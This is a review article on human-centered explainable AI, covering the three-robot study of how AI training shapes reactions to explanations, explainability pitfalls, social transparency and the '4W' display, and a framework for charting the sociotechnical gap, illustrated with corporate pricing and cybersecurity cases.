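# Human-centered explainable AI: social transparency, the sociotechnical gap and seamful design

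## Human-centered explainable AI and the effect of a reader's AI background

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of research that tries to make the decisions or behavior of AI systems understandable to people. Even experts find it hard to interpret how many current systems, especially deep neural networks, reach their outputs. Researchers have mostly responded with algorithmic transparency, which means showing how a model works or what drove its output. Saliency maps are a typical example. They mark the regions of an image that most strongly affected a neural network's classification (Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji, *Emergent, not Immanent*, 2026). If a network labels a photograph "wolf", a viewer can use the map to check whether the animal or the snow behind it drove the label.

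Human-centered explainable AI (HCXAI) starts from the criticism that explanation displays leave out the person looking at them. Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl, both then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, introduced the approach in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) with the question "explainable to whom?" The engineer of a self-driving car and its passenger, for example, need different things from an explanation. Ehsan and Riedl did not object to technical work on models, but they doubted that explainability is a property of the model alone and suggested that it may depend just as much on whoever interprets the output. They also pointed out that people mostly use consequential AI systems inside organizations, among colleagues they answer to.

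Since 2021 a workshop at CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction, has gathered researchers around this approach. Ehsan led the first two editions, which drew more than 220 participants; Riedl, Elizabeth Anne Watkins and Philipp Wintersberger have been among the co-organizers. The organizers want to turn the general idea into usable frameworks, design guidelines and evaluation methods. For the fourth edition, Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, asked whether opening the "black box" was still a realistic goal with large language models. Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *New Frontiers of Human-centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, added audits, as well as benchmarks for these models. The sixth and latest edition, at CHI 2026 in Barcelona, turned to AI agents. Its abstract, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, argues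 that users of an agent need to understand the chain of actions it could trigger.

Ehsan, Riedl and their co-authors have developed the approach by studying what happens when users see which colleagues did what with an AI's output, when and why. They have also mapped the gap between social needs and technical support, and looked for places where a system's design assumptions fail. Their work on readers' AI backgrounds is closest to the original question.

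### Three robots, one policy

Developers tend to design explanations as if the users were people like themselves. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) describe a resulting gap between the creators and consumers of AI, in which users interpret an explanation differently from how its developer expected. To study how training in AI affects this gap, they compared two groups in an experiment first posted in 2021 and presented at CHI in 2024.

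One group was 96 undergraduates at a large US public university who were enrolled in an AI course usually taken in the third year. They had already sat exams on reinforcement learning, the technique behind the robots in the experiment. The other group was 83 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A screening test admitted only workers who reported that they knew nothing about programming or AI and had never taken an AI class. All participants were adults aged 25 or younger, and the groups did not differ measurably in age or education level.

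Participants imagined themselves as space explorers trapped under a dome, dependent on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched six videos in which three robots succeeded and failed. One trained agent had produced the moves for all three robots, so their actions were identical and only the accompanying text differed. One robot gave reasons in everyday English, another only named its action ("I will move right"), and the third displayed unlabeled numbers.

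These numbers were Q-values. In tabular Q-learning, a program keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation, an estimate of the reward that will follow, now and later, from taking that action there. During training it corrects the entries by a rule of this form:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward just received and s′ the situation that results. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, α sets the size of each correction, and γ sets the weight of later rewards. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. The table therefore ranks actions but does not record why one is better than another. The effect of a boulder approaching from the left, for example, is combined with everything else into a single number. The numbers also had no labels, so viewers could not tell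 which action each one belonged to.

A separate language system, trained on explanations that people had given, produced the reasons in English. Ehsan and colleagues describe the method as generating a rationale as if a human had performed the action and voiced an inner monologue. The reasons are therefore plausible accounts of a move but do not report the computation behind it.

After watching the videos, participants ranked the three robots, without ties, on five dimensions: confidence in the robot's ability, intelligence, understandability, friendliness, and willingness to give it a second chance after a failure. They had to justify each ranking in writing.

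### How the groups ranked them

Across all dimensions, participants ranked the reason-giving robot highest by a wide margin. Its odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times those of the action-naming robot, whose odds were 2.66 times those of the numerical robot. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a one-in-four chance gives odds of 1 to 3. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. Because this is not a ratio of probabilities, 5.5 does not mean "5.5 times as often". Under the fitted model, the reason-giving robot had about a 65% chance of ranking first, compared with 25% for the action-naming robot and 11% for the numerical robot.

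The two groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the reason-giving robot, but they did differ on the other two. The odds of a higher rank for the numerical robot were 2.15 times greater among the AI students, while the odds for the action-naming robot were 1.99 times greater among people without AI knowledge. These two results largely reflect the same difference. Ties were not allowed and the reason-giving robot ranked about equally well in both groups, so if one group ranked the numerical robot higher, it had to rank the action-naming robot lower.

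Nor did the students like the numbers best. The appendix tables show that even among them the overall odds favored named actions over numbers, by a ratio of 1.6. Among people without AI knowledge the ratio was 6.9. For the most part, then, a background in AI went with a milder dislike of the numbers. Pairwise tests within each group give the detail:

| Dimension | Students in an AI course | People without AI knowledge |
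|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Reasons first; named actions and numbers level | Reasons and named actions level; numbers last |
| Friendliness | Reasons, named actions, numbers | Reasons, named actions, numbers |
| Intelligence | Reasons, numbers, named actions | No preference |
| Second chance | Reasons first; named actions and numbers level | Reasons and named actions level; numbers last |
| Understandability | Reasons, named actions, numbers | Reasons and named actions level; numbers last |

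Intelligence ratings were an exception, because the students judged the numerical robot more intelligent than the action-naming robot even though they found it harder to understand. The other group had no preference. That alone doesn't establish that the groups differ, but the direct comparison in the appendix supports a difference. The odds ratio between named actions and numbers differed by a factor of three between the groups, which chance alone would seldom produce (p = 0.014). Most of this difference seems to come from the students' low opinion of the action-naming robot, as the groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of the numerical robot's intelligence.

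### Why unlabelled numbers impressed people

Ehsan and colleagues used two ideas to interpret the written justifications: heuristics (mental shortcuts) and appropriation. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking ("System 1") from slow, deliberate thinking ("System 2"). Many participants apparently relied on the fast kind, although designers of explanations tend to assume that readers will use the slow kind.

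The students' shortcut was to take numbers as a sign of mathematics, mathematics as a sign of an algorithm, and an algorithm as a sign of intelligence. One said the robot's "under-the-hood math" made it more trustworthy. Another thought it "clearly had an algorithm that worked" but admitted having no idea what it would do next. Only a small minority worked out that the robot took the action with the highest number, and even fewer guessed that the numbers had to do with rewards, although the whole class had taken exams on the subject. All three robots ran on the same algorithm, and the numbers only made one of them look more like AI.

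Some people without AI knowledge reached a similar conclusion for the opposite reason. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the robot's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Others saw numbers as a sign of precision and words as subjective and uncertain.

Appropriation means using a design in a way its designers did not plan. The students wanted to diagnose problems. They imagined debugging the robot after a failure and assumed that the numbers would help, either immediately or after they had worked out the pattern with pen and paper. "As an engineer, I want to fix things," one explained. The Q-values would have disappointed them, because Q-values show which action the agent valued most but not how it came to value it. People without AI knowledge wanted affirmation. They liked the robot that named its actions because its words matched its movements, which they took as a sign that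 it was working steadily. Ehsan and colleagues had included that robot as a neutral baseline and had not expected anyone to find explanatory value in it.

The paper attributes these lines of thought to "many" or "some" participants and gives no counts. Its summary, that both groups had "unwarranted faith in numbers", fits the students better than the people without AI knowledge, who put the numerical robot last on four dimensions out of five. On the fifth, intelligence, they showed no preference between the robots, which was correct because the robots shared one policy. Their comments show only that some of them had bad reasons for rating the numbers as highly as they did, though this is still worrying for anyone who designs a dashboard.

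### What the comparison can support

The study did not randomly assign participants to AI training, so it cannot show that the training caused the differences. One group was a class at a single university and the other a paid online workforce, and matching them on age and education does not remove their other differences. Ehsan and colleagues mention familiarity with technology and prior use of AI. People who already trust numbers may also be more likely to sign up for AI courses. Testing the same students before and after the course would help separate the effect of training from existing preferences, and students at the same university who take no AI courses would make a closer comparison group.

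The students also stand in for developers, which is an even weaker inference. Ehsan and colleagues chose them partly because professional habits form during training, which is a fair reason for studying students. But an engineer who has spent years debugging such agents may know that a row of unlabelled Q-values is useless. The study can't show whether this is true, because it compares students who are at best future creators with one kind of consumer.

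Participants only reported which robot seemed more understandable or inspired more confidence. They never had to predict a robot's next move, which would have tested understanding, or decide whether to follow its advice, which would have tested reliance. A forced ranking is also relative, so a robot can come first on understandability even if nobody understands it well. The results are good evidence that people with different training perceive the same display differently, and that people read things into explanations that the designers never put there. They are only suggestive about the kind of over-trust that matters for safety, where somebody acts on a bad output.

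### Explainability pitfalls and the proposed remedies

The faith in numbers became the main example of a broader concept, the explainability pitfall. *Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024; first version posted in 2021) defines this as an unanticipated negative effect of adding AI explanations that emerges even though nobody intends to manipulate the user. Designers build dark patterns, by contrast, in order to deceive. A pitfall can become a dark pattern, since anyone who learns that numbers inspire trust can add numbers for that purpose. The organizers of MIRAGE, a workshop at the 2026 ACM conference on intelligent user interfaces (IUI), have adopted both terms to classify the harms that explanations can do.

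The distinction is useful because it shows that good intentions don't excuse a design team. A team can mislead people without meaning to, and it won't find out unless it watches them use the system. The robots are a little awkward as a case study, though, because the numerical display was a baseline that Ehsan and colleagues had stripped of labels, and no participant came to harm through it. The reason-giving robot may be the likelier pitfall in practice. Participants in both groups warmed to its personality and jokes, and many wanted it to succeed, yet its sentences didn't show them the actual computation. Ehsan and colleagues warn that such rationales are no use for debugging, but they worry much less about the trust that a fluent rationale can win.

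Most of the remedies in *The Who in XAI* are meant to slow readers down. Designers could add "cognitive forcing functions", such as prompts or delays that interrupt a snap judgment. They could pair words with numbers, so that a user reads a sentence and can expand it to see the Q-values. Training could include simulated cases in which the numbers are faulty or, for people who equate obscurity with intelligence, cases in which an indecipherable display is gibberish. Designers could also tell users how little Q-values explain and give them a way to report how they actually use an explanation. Ehsan and colleagues recommend courses in critical data studies and human-centered data science for AI students. Ehsan and Riedl also recommend programs inside organizations that teach designers and users to recognize pitfalls and encourage staff to resist pressure for adoption regardless of the consequences.

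Constant deliberation is tiring, and users become less satisfied with systems that demand it, so Ehsan and colleagues ask for a balance between fast and slow thinking. They did not test any of the remedies, though the simplest, labelling the numbers, would have been easy to try.

### Later studies of expertise

More recent work answers some of the questions the robot study left open, though "expertise" does not always mean the same thing across studies. Training can lead to real comprehension as well as misplaced confidence. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which 36 people examined explanations of a system that builds machine-learning models automatically. Only the machine-learning experts came to understand the learning process better. Participants without that expertise prioritized surrogate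 models, which are simpler models that approximate the behavior of the whole system.

Language models can now easily produce explanations in the style of the reason-giving robot. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people standard XAI charts with and without a language model's written explanation. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, and people with the least previous exposure to XAI gained most. That fits the robot study, where participants without AI knowledge got little from bare numbers and much more from words. As with the robot's reasons, people who feel that they understand a model may be mistaken. In the *When AI Persuades* experiment (2026), people with little familiarity with AI trusted deliberately misleading explanations more than experts did (average ratings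 of 4.72 and 4.21).

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports how people used AI explanations when answering questions in the style of the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it in 62.5% of the cases where it was right and corrected it in 27.5% of the cases where it was wrong. With explanations from a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, though participants still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. With the AI's predicted probabilities instead of explanations, the figures were 55.0% and 35.0%. Participants who saw probabilities therefore agreed with the AI less often than those who saw only its answer, whether it was right or wrong. This does not suggest blind faith in numbers, although a probability attached to an answer is far easier to interpret than an unlabelled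 Q-value.

Knowledge of the problem itself may matter as much as knowledge of AI. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), lay participants rated how familiar they were with each question. People who knew the answer could check the AI without help. Those with some familiarity but no confident answer did best with explanations that gave points for and against the AI's response, which also kept false trust lowest. This is close to a test of the critical reflection that Ehsan and Riedl recommend, and the result is encouraging. People who could not solve the problem at all did better with any of the explanations, including a plain summary of the model's reasoning, than with the solution alone.

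## Social transparency: showing how colleagues acted on the AI's advice

A seller at a cloud software company has to bid for a contract with a large financial institution. The company's pricing tool recommends a price and shows how the model arrived at it. The explanation looks sound, so the seller bids that price, but the client signs with a competitor. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues based this example in *Expanding Explainability* (2021) on incidents their interviewees described.

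The model may not have made a mistake. The client may have had a fixed budget, or a pandemic may have changed what anyone was willing to pay. Other sellers in the company might have known this, but the tool had nowhere to record it. Unlike the robot experiment, which concerned what readers bring to an explanation, this case concerns a seller who lacked information that no explanation of the model could contain.

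Social transparency, the proposed remedy, means showing users of an AI system how other people acted on its outputs, and why. Ehsan and colleagues count this as explanation because they define an explanation broadly, as an answer to a why-question, and the seller's question is "why should I accept this price?" The seller needs a note about the client's budget whatever it is called, though one could reasonably object to the word "explanation" because the note explains the client and not the AI.

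The idea is older than its use in AI. Thomas Erickson and Wendy Kellogg proposed "social translucence", the principle that digital systems should show cues of other people's presence and activity so that users can apply familiar social rules online. In *Social transparency in networked information exchange* (2012), Stuart, Dabbish and colleagues then used the term "social transparency" for online networks, where people can also watch exchanges between others. They described features these networks already had, whereas Ehsan and colleagues had to invent features for AI tools. AI research has also used the term differently. In the scenarios of *In AI We Trust?* (2019), it meant showing what an AI had recommended for other people, such as other defendants in court. Participants rated decision processes more highly when they included this information.

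A company can add social transparency without opening or changing the model, because colleagues can annotate the output of a "black box" as easily as that of a simple formula. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) makes this point in its case for social transparency in the era of large language models.

### The 4W

To find out what such a display should contain, Ehsan and colleagues held four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies. Participants sketched what they would want to know about other users of an AI tool in sales, hiring, healthcare or cybersecurity. Their ideas converged on the "4W": who did what with the AI system, when, and why. Earlier designs for shared software had covered who, what and when, so the new element was "why".

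The researchers then drew a mock-up of a pricing tool. It showed the AI's price and technical explanation, with a summary below of how many teammates had received the recommendation and how many had sold at that price. Three entries about individual colleagues followed. In later interviews, 29 people ranked the four elements by importance, starting from 1 (most important).

| Element | On screen | What it helps the user do | Mean rank |
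|---|---|---|---|
| What | Whether the colleague accepted the AI's price, and whether the sale succeeded | Judge the AI's record and decide whether to read on | 1.90 |
| Why | A comment in the colleague's own words | Learn what the model left out and justify a different decision | 1.97 |
| Who | Name, job title and photograph | Decide how much weight to give the entry and find someone to ask | 3.03 |
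| When | Date of the decision | Check whether the case is still relevant | 3.10 |

The mean ranks of "what" and "why" differ by only 0.07, which across 29 participants is a total of two rank places. "Who" and "when" are just as close, so the ranking mainly separates "what" and "why" from "who" and "when". The order stayed the same when participants imagined a similar display in their own line of work.

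Participants wanted to see a snapshot of the outcome first, with the reasons available if the outcome looked interesting. They worried that some comments would be poor and that others might reveal confidential information. Most salespeople welcomed full visibility of names and photographs, while many participants from healthcare and government services had concerns. Dates mattered partly because one invented colleague had cited Covid-19 and the interviews took place during the pandemic.

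*Addressing Social Misattributions of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a fifth W, "which", to identify which social roles a user attributes to a language model and which of them are justified in that setting. For example, a user might treat a general chatbot as a therapist. The fifth W fits social transparency less closely because it concerns users' beliefs about the model, while the original four record what colleagues did with it.

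### Three levels of context

Ehsan and colleagues sorted the interviewees' reactions into three levels of context that the 4W make visible. At the technological level, users see the AI's past recommendations and what people did with them. A seller can't learn from a test score how the tool's prices fared with actual clients. Many participants reported adjusting their trust in the AI after reading the entries, and some trusted it less and themselves more. The claimed effect is calibrated trust, meaning that people rely on the system only as much as its reliability warrants. Three hand-picked cases are a weak basis for calibrating trust, though a long and complete record could be a good one.

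The second level is the past decision. Here participants spoke of "crew knowledge", the informal know-how that a team picks up on the job and seldom writes down, such as a client's quirks. (Most of them said "tribal knowledge". The researchers changed the term after consulting people it might affect, and the participants accepted the substitute.) Crew knowledge can supply facts missing from the model's inputs and give users earlier cases to compare with their own. One seller saw why a previous client had paid less than the recommended price but did not follow that precedent, reasoning that circumstances had changed and that a growing customer could now pay more.

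Colleagues' past decisions can also give users grounds to reject the AI's advice. Most participants' employers required them to use AI tools, and contesting a recommendation often meant extra reports and a manual review. Knowing that a colleague had contested a recommendation made it less frightening to do so. "It distributes the risk," a security analyst said. But users also need a practical way to contest the AI. Even if a display shows that a director once overruled it, only the employer can make doing so quick and safe for a junior analyst.

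At the organizational level, users learn what the company tolerates and values, and who knows what. Participants who read about a director's discount inferred that the company put customer relationships ahead of margin. They thought such records would help newcomers learn the job and help auditors trace responsibility after something went wrong. Over time, a team might develop what psychologists call a transactive memory system, in which people remember who knows something, so they don't all have to know it themselves.

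### The pricing interviews

The 29 interviewees came from six companies and had all used, designed or developed AI systems that several people shared. Fewer than a third were sellers, and most of the others worked in cybersecurity or healthcare. In a video call, each played a salesperson offering access-management software to a fictional client. They first saw the AI's recommended price of $100 and the factors behind it, such as the cost price and sales quotas. They then set a price and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10. The interviewer then revealed the summary and the three colleagues' entries one by one, discussed them, and asked again for a price and a confidence rating.

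The mean price fell from $110.7 to $73.8, and 26 of the 29 participants lowered theirs. The prices also moved closer together, with the standard deviation falling from $57.2 to $15.8. Mean confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3, and 24 participants became more confident. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that the added context helped participants price more cautiously and feel surer of their decisions.

The figures are striking but hard to interpret because there was no control group, so nobody knows how far prices would have moved after a second look and a conversation with an interviewer alone. The content of the entries is a bigger problem. One of the invented colleagues was a director who had sold below cost to keep a customer, and participants took this as permission to offer discounts. If the director had held out for $120, the same display might have pushed prices up. A comparison group shown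 different comments would have separated the effect of seeing colleagues' decisions from the effect of seeing these particular decisions.

The scenario also had no correct price. Calling a one-third price cut "cautious" is odd, because it lowers the risk of losing the bid but raises the risk of selling at a loss. The narrower spread could mean that participants understood the situation better, or that they had all copied the same three people. Either would raise confidence, so a rise in confidence does not show that judgment improved.

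Ehsan and colleagues state that they did not design the study to measure effects and that readers should treat its findings as formative. The interviews are more convincing as evidence that workers need to know how their colleagues acted on the AI's advice, because people don't usually go to much trouble for information they can do without. Some cybersecurity teams already tracked past decisions with their own tools, and one kept a timeline of false alarms by hand. Colleagues also messaged each other to ask what they had done with the AI's alerts.

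### Four problems and the suggested remedies

Participants worried first about privacy. A record of who overruled the AI, and with what result, also shows how each employee performed, and one analyst warned that organizations inclined toward surveillance would use it that way. *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024), a review of workplace systems that use AI to link knowledge to people, warns that their inaccuracies can affect how employees see each other and themselves. Some participants suggested showing only a general profile or job position, or combining the entries into totals, and one wanted each team to set its own limits. But readers can't telephone an anonymous colleague, and in a small team a job title and a date may identify the person anyway.

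They also feared groupthink and deference to senior people or friends. A manager in human resources was reluctant to use such a display in hiring because bias there has such serious consequences. This problem has the weakest remedy. Ehsan and colleagues call for managing these biases carefully and suggest keeping the social information separate from the technical explanation, so that users know which of the two they are trusting. Hiding names and photographs would remove some cues to status, but a job title alone can carry a lot of authority. Security work may be especially prone to these biases. *Guidance Source Matters* (2025), which compares guidance from an AI, an expert and a group of analysts, cites a finding that people tend to imitate others when making uncertain information-security decisions.

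The mock-up had three entries, but a busy sales team could produce thousands. Participants proposed preventing overload with summaries and statistics, or with a display that appears only when the user wants it. Ehsan and colleagues also suggest filters and a way for users to define which past cases count as similar. They want the display to flag changes in the model too, because an old entry may describe a system that behaved differently.

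Finally, writing the entries takes work that mostly benefits other people. A designer in oncology said it was hard to get feedback from doctors because they had no time to spare. The suggested solution is to make contributing easier and its benefits more visible. Software could automatically log who did what and when, but someone still has to write down the reason, which participants valued almost as much as the outcome.

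### Calibrated trust and borrowed trust

Several participants said they would trust the AI more if people they trusted were using it, which one called "transitive trust". Ehsan and colleagues distinguish this from trust based on a better understanding of the system, but present both as routes to appropriate trust. Transitive trust is much less dependable, because it matches the AI's reliability only if the colleague's own trust does.

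*Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013), an experiment on recommendations that show who else liked something, describes the mechanism as social proof, in which people follow others because they assume that others have reasons. This assumption can fail in a shared record. Suppose twenty sellers have accepted the AI's price. If each of them examined the case independently, their agreement is evidence that the price is reasonable. But if the second seller accepted because the first had, and the rest followed, the twenty acceptances reflect only one judgment.

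Recorded outcomes help, but they don't show what would have happened if the user had made a different choice. When a seller rejects the AI's price, offers a discount and closes the sale, nobody learns whether the client would have paid the full price. The entry looks like a success for the seller and a failure for the AI, although the AI's price may have been right. A written reason such as "The client had a budget freeze until June" offers some protection because the next user can check whether it applies, which they can't do with "the director accepted".

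Social approval can also make people more comfortable with AI, whether or not the AI is reliable. In the online experiment *Would I regret being different?* (2025), choosing AI amplified regret, but less so when the researchers presented AI use as the norm. This resembles the analyst's point about distributing risk, except that here the norm favored using the AI. Seeing colleagues' decisions can give people the courage to refuse bad advice, but it could also remove their doubts about accepting it if most of those colleagues favor the AI.

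Trust can come from institutions as well as colleagues. *Social Explainability of AI* (Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that most passengers don't understand planes but board them because they trust the authorities that regulate aviation. Its "social explanations" therefore covered external certification, data security and privacy rather than other users' decisions. Among people with low digital literacy, purely technical explanations produced the lowest trust and social ones the highest. People with high digital literacy trusted the system more when they got more technical information. As in the robot study, the same explanation affected different readers differently. But the study measured how much people trusted the system, and more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

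### Later tests with other people's decisions

Software developers had mixed reactions to a similar idea. In *It would work for me too*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 developers about online communities and then showed mock-ups to 11 others. The mock-ups added statistics to GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. These statistics showed how often other users had accepted, edited or rejected a suggestion, broken down by job title.

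One participant expected to "definitely have more trust" in Copilot after seeing that 578 other people had used the snippet or at least looked at it. This is a clear case of borrowed trust, and it resembles the AI students' unwarranted faith in numbers. Others were unimpressed because code that works in someone else's project may fail in theirs. One said they often rejected suggestions because they were experimenting, so a high rejection rate might be a poor measure of quality. Participants wanted to know why people had acted as they did and how similar their tasks had been. Like the interviewees in the pricing study, they also worried about privacy and interruptions. Nobody used a working version, so the findings cover developers' expectations rather than their behavior.

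*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) measured behavior in three preregistered, randomized experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right about 15 of them. Some also saw an answer from another worker, who had judged the reviews without seeing the AI's answer and gave no reasons. The experiments therefore tested something close to the "what" of the 4W alone.

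In the first experiment, with 428 participants, the peer's answer reduced over-reliance (agreeing with the AI when it was wrong) but increased under-reliance (disagreeing with the AI when it was right). Accuracy did not change significantly, partly because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Over-reliance therefore had to fall by three percentage points to offset each one-point rise in under-reliance.

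A peer's disagreement made people less likely to follow the AI, whether or not the AI was right, but a peer's agreement did not make them more likely to follow it. In this setting, that offers some reassurance about groupthink. However, the peers were anonymous strangers, and participants saw only one at a time. A respected director or a count of 578 users may well have more influence. Some of the peers were also poor advisers. The AI was right on 75% of the reviews, and the group that disagreed with it most matched its answers on only 30%, so those peers could have been right on at most 55%.

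The second experiment, with 516 participants, varied the stated source of the second opinion. It made no significant difference whether participants thought the opinion came from a person or another AI. Two of the four groups that received second opinions were significantly less accurate than the group that saw only the AI's advice.

In the third experiment, 336 participants worked through the same reviews, and those offered second opinions had to click a button to see one. Across all participants, the results were much as before. Among those who asked for a second opinion at least once, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance, but only where the peers mostly agreed with the AI. Lu and colleagues compared these participants with similar ones in the control group, but the comparison is weaker than a fully randomized one because these participants chose to ask. The result still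 gives some support to the interviewees who wanted to see colleagues' decisions on request rather than always on the screen.

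## Charting the gap between social needs and technical support

Showing users what their colleagues did helps only if they struggle with an AI tool because they lack that information. The cause might instead be outdated data, a model that nobody can inspect or a rule that punishes mistakes. In *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Saha and colleagues (2023) built a framework on the older idea of the sociotechnical gap to help organizations identify the cause.

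### Ackerman's gap

The idea of a sociotechnical gap comes from computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of how people work together through computers. After a decade of findings about what groups need from such systems, Ackerman (2000) concluded in *The Intellectual Challenge of CSCW* that nobody knew how to build systems that fully met those needs. He defined the gap as the distance between the social needs designers know a system must meet and those technology can meet.

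Ackerman's main example was P3P, a proposed privacy standard for the web. A website would declare its privacy practices in machine-readable form, and the user's browser would compare them with the user's own preferences. If they matched, the browser would continue without interrupting the user. But to state those preferences fully, the user would have to decide whether each possible recipient could have each piece of personal information. Sorting recipients into groups helps only a little, because a professor who hides a home telephone number from all students may still want to give it to one honours student for a consultation. People make such exceptions with little thought, but software needs an explicit rule. Ackerman concluded that systems lacked the nuance, flexibility and tolerance for ambiguity that people show in ordinary dealings.

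Ackerman thought the gap would last, though he did not claim to have proved it. He did not blame designers' ignorance, because by then many of them understood the social findings well and still could not build systems to match. He allowed that neural networks or some other new technology might close the gap one day. But researchers had been trying for at least 20 years, so he recommended treating it as permanent until someone showed otherwise. He also accepted that people would adapt to the limits of their tools, but he did not want designers to force them to.

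Ehsan and colleagues put more weight on change. Users' needs keep shifting while a technical system stays much the same, so a solution that fits this year may not fit next year. Ackerman's description of computers as "rigid and brittle" is less apt now that software can handle everyday language. But more flexible software won't remove the conflicts of interest behind some of the CSCW findings he relied on. Managers and workers often have different incentives, and people share less when visibility exposes them to criticism.

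Ackerman suggested two practical responses to the gap. Palliatives ease its effects through politics, education or the way a project treats its users. Examples include giving trade unions a role in system design, as Scandinavian projects did, and teaching programmers what computers cannot do for social life. First-order approximations are workable solutions to part of a problem, with known trade-offs. Email is an example, since people find it useful even though it leaves out a lot of social context. For P3P, he proposed small "privacy critics" that would warn users about a website, for instance because other consumers had complained about it, and leave the decision to them.

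Ehsan and colleagues want XAI teams to understand the gap before trying to fill it. They compare it to a canyon, where builders need to know the terrain before choosing where to put a bridge. In practice, understanding the gap is less separate from trying to fill it, since the two companies they worked with had spent millions of dollars building their tools and wanted staff to use them. The advice is still good for teams that tend to add another chart when users ignore an explanation.

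### Kuro and the six blocks

The framework grew out of a year's work at "SalesCorp", a pseudonym for a large technology company. SalesCorp had spent $5 million on Kuro, an AI tool that recommended prices for deals typically worth between $500,000 and $2 million. Kuro was 90% accurate and showed a confidence score and the three most important features behind each price. Yet only 10% of sellers used it, and only 2% of those found it useful. The company brought in one of the paper's authors to help.

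The researchers held two workshops, each with 28 people. In the first, four teams together listed seven technical and twelve social topics that anyone studying the problem ought to consider. They agreed that 19 was too many to be practical, so they merged teams and grouped similar topics until they had three technical and three social ones.

The second workshop was meant to fill these six blocks with questions. The researchers brought their own questionnaires, but participants objected to new paperwork when the company already had documents that would serve. The framework therefore borrows most of its tools. Datasheets for Datasets are questionnaires about a dataset's origins and processing, and Model Cards are short reports on a model's purpose and performance. The XAI Question Bank links the questions users ask, such as "why?" and "what if?", to types of explanation. Value Sensitive Design,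 a set of exercises for finding out what matters to the people around a technology, covers much of the social side.

| Wing | Block | What the team tries to find out | Suggested tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Data | Where the data came from and what they can reveal | Datasheets for Datasets |
| Technical | Model | What the model can and cannot do | Model Cards |
| Technical | Explanations | What kinds of explanation the system can give, and how it produces them | XAI Question Bank |
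| Social | Trust | How far users trust the AI now, and when they should | Surveys, interviews, Value Sensitive Design |
| Social | Actionability | What users need before they can act on an explanation | Social transparency, interviews |
| Social | Values | Where the organization's aims and individuals' expectations conflict | Value Sensitive Design, workshops |

A team can start with any block and return to it later. It labels what it learns on the first visit "baseline understanding". If it returns because of a discovery elsewhere, it labels the new findings "updated understanding". Either can lead to a "design recommendation", which may concern the software or company policy. The team stops when it learns nothing new from further questions.

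At SalesCorp, the team could not fully document the technical side because outside vendors had supplied part of the model. The researchers left those entries in the Model Card blank as a reminder of what the company did not know. On the social side, inexperienced sellers saw Kuro as "godlike" and felt unable to disagree with it, so they avoided it. Experienced sellers thought they knew better. Overriding a price meant audits and escalations, and nobody had told junior sellers how large a change was acceptable. Kuro's designers had also assumed that one person would work with one AI, but a team of five typically served each client. Sellers worked around this by walking over to ask each other.

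The researchers first tried a simple remedy. Sellers pinned a shared spreadsheet in their chat channel, and whenever Kuro gave a borderline recommendation, they noted in a tweet-length comment whether they had accepted it and why. They made more than 400 entries within a week and began voting for useful comments. Engagement with Kuro rose to 42%. The company then built the 4W (who did what, when and why) into the tool itself, and engagement reached 87%.

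The spreadsheet may not be an example of the gap Ackerman described, because he was writing about things that engineers did not know how to build, and any office can set up a spreadsheet. Much of the trouble at SalesCorp seems to have come from nobody asking the sellers how they worked, which is an explanation Ackerman rejected for the gap in general. If anything, this makes the framework more useful to companies, because they can meet a need more easily when it has only been overlooked.

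The 28 workshop participants were engineers, data scientists, product managers, user researchers, responsible-AI managers and vice presidents, but no sellers took part. The researchers consulted sellers separately, but people who build and manage AI chose the social blocks, after an introduction to human-centered XAI that included the earlier work on social transparency. The three social blocks closely match the three levels of context in that work, and social transparency is also the suggested tool for actionability. A team that follows the framework is therefore quite likely to conclude that it needs the 4W.

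### A prototype for mental health care

The second case adds breadth but little evidence about remedies. Researchers and clinicians at a health system in the northeastern United States built a prototype that drew insights from Facebook data volunteered by psychiatric patients. They tested it in 13 interviews and in focus groups with 13 participants. Clinicians doubted that posts reflect a patient's actual life and worried that patients would censor themselves once they knew who was reading. They also feared legal liability if the tool revealed worsening symptoms and they could not act.

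Ehsan and colleagues sorted these concerns into the six blocks from SalesCorp. They suggested adding both the AI's insights and notes from team meetings to the health record, and showing each clinician how others had used the insights. A therapist could then see, for example, that a psychiatrist had disregarded an apparent decline. These remained ideas for later versions.

### Atlas, block by block

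The fullest test took place over 18 months at "SecureCorp", a cybersecurity company whose clients are mainly banks. Its $10 million AI system, Atlas, helped analysts find ports that people had opened in a firewall and forgotten to close, which can let attackers in. Atlas was reportedly 92% accurate, but engagement was only 2%.

After shadowing ten analysts for two weeks, the researchers concluded that analysts were not comfortable acting on Atlas's explanations, so they began with the actionability block. Everyone in the department knew about "Julie", an analyst who lost her job after following a mistaken recommendation to close some ports. Analysts also felt cut off from their colleagues because Atlas did not support the collaborative side of their work.

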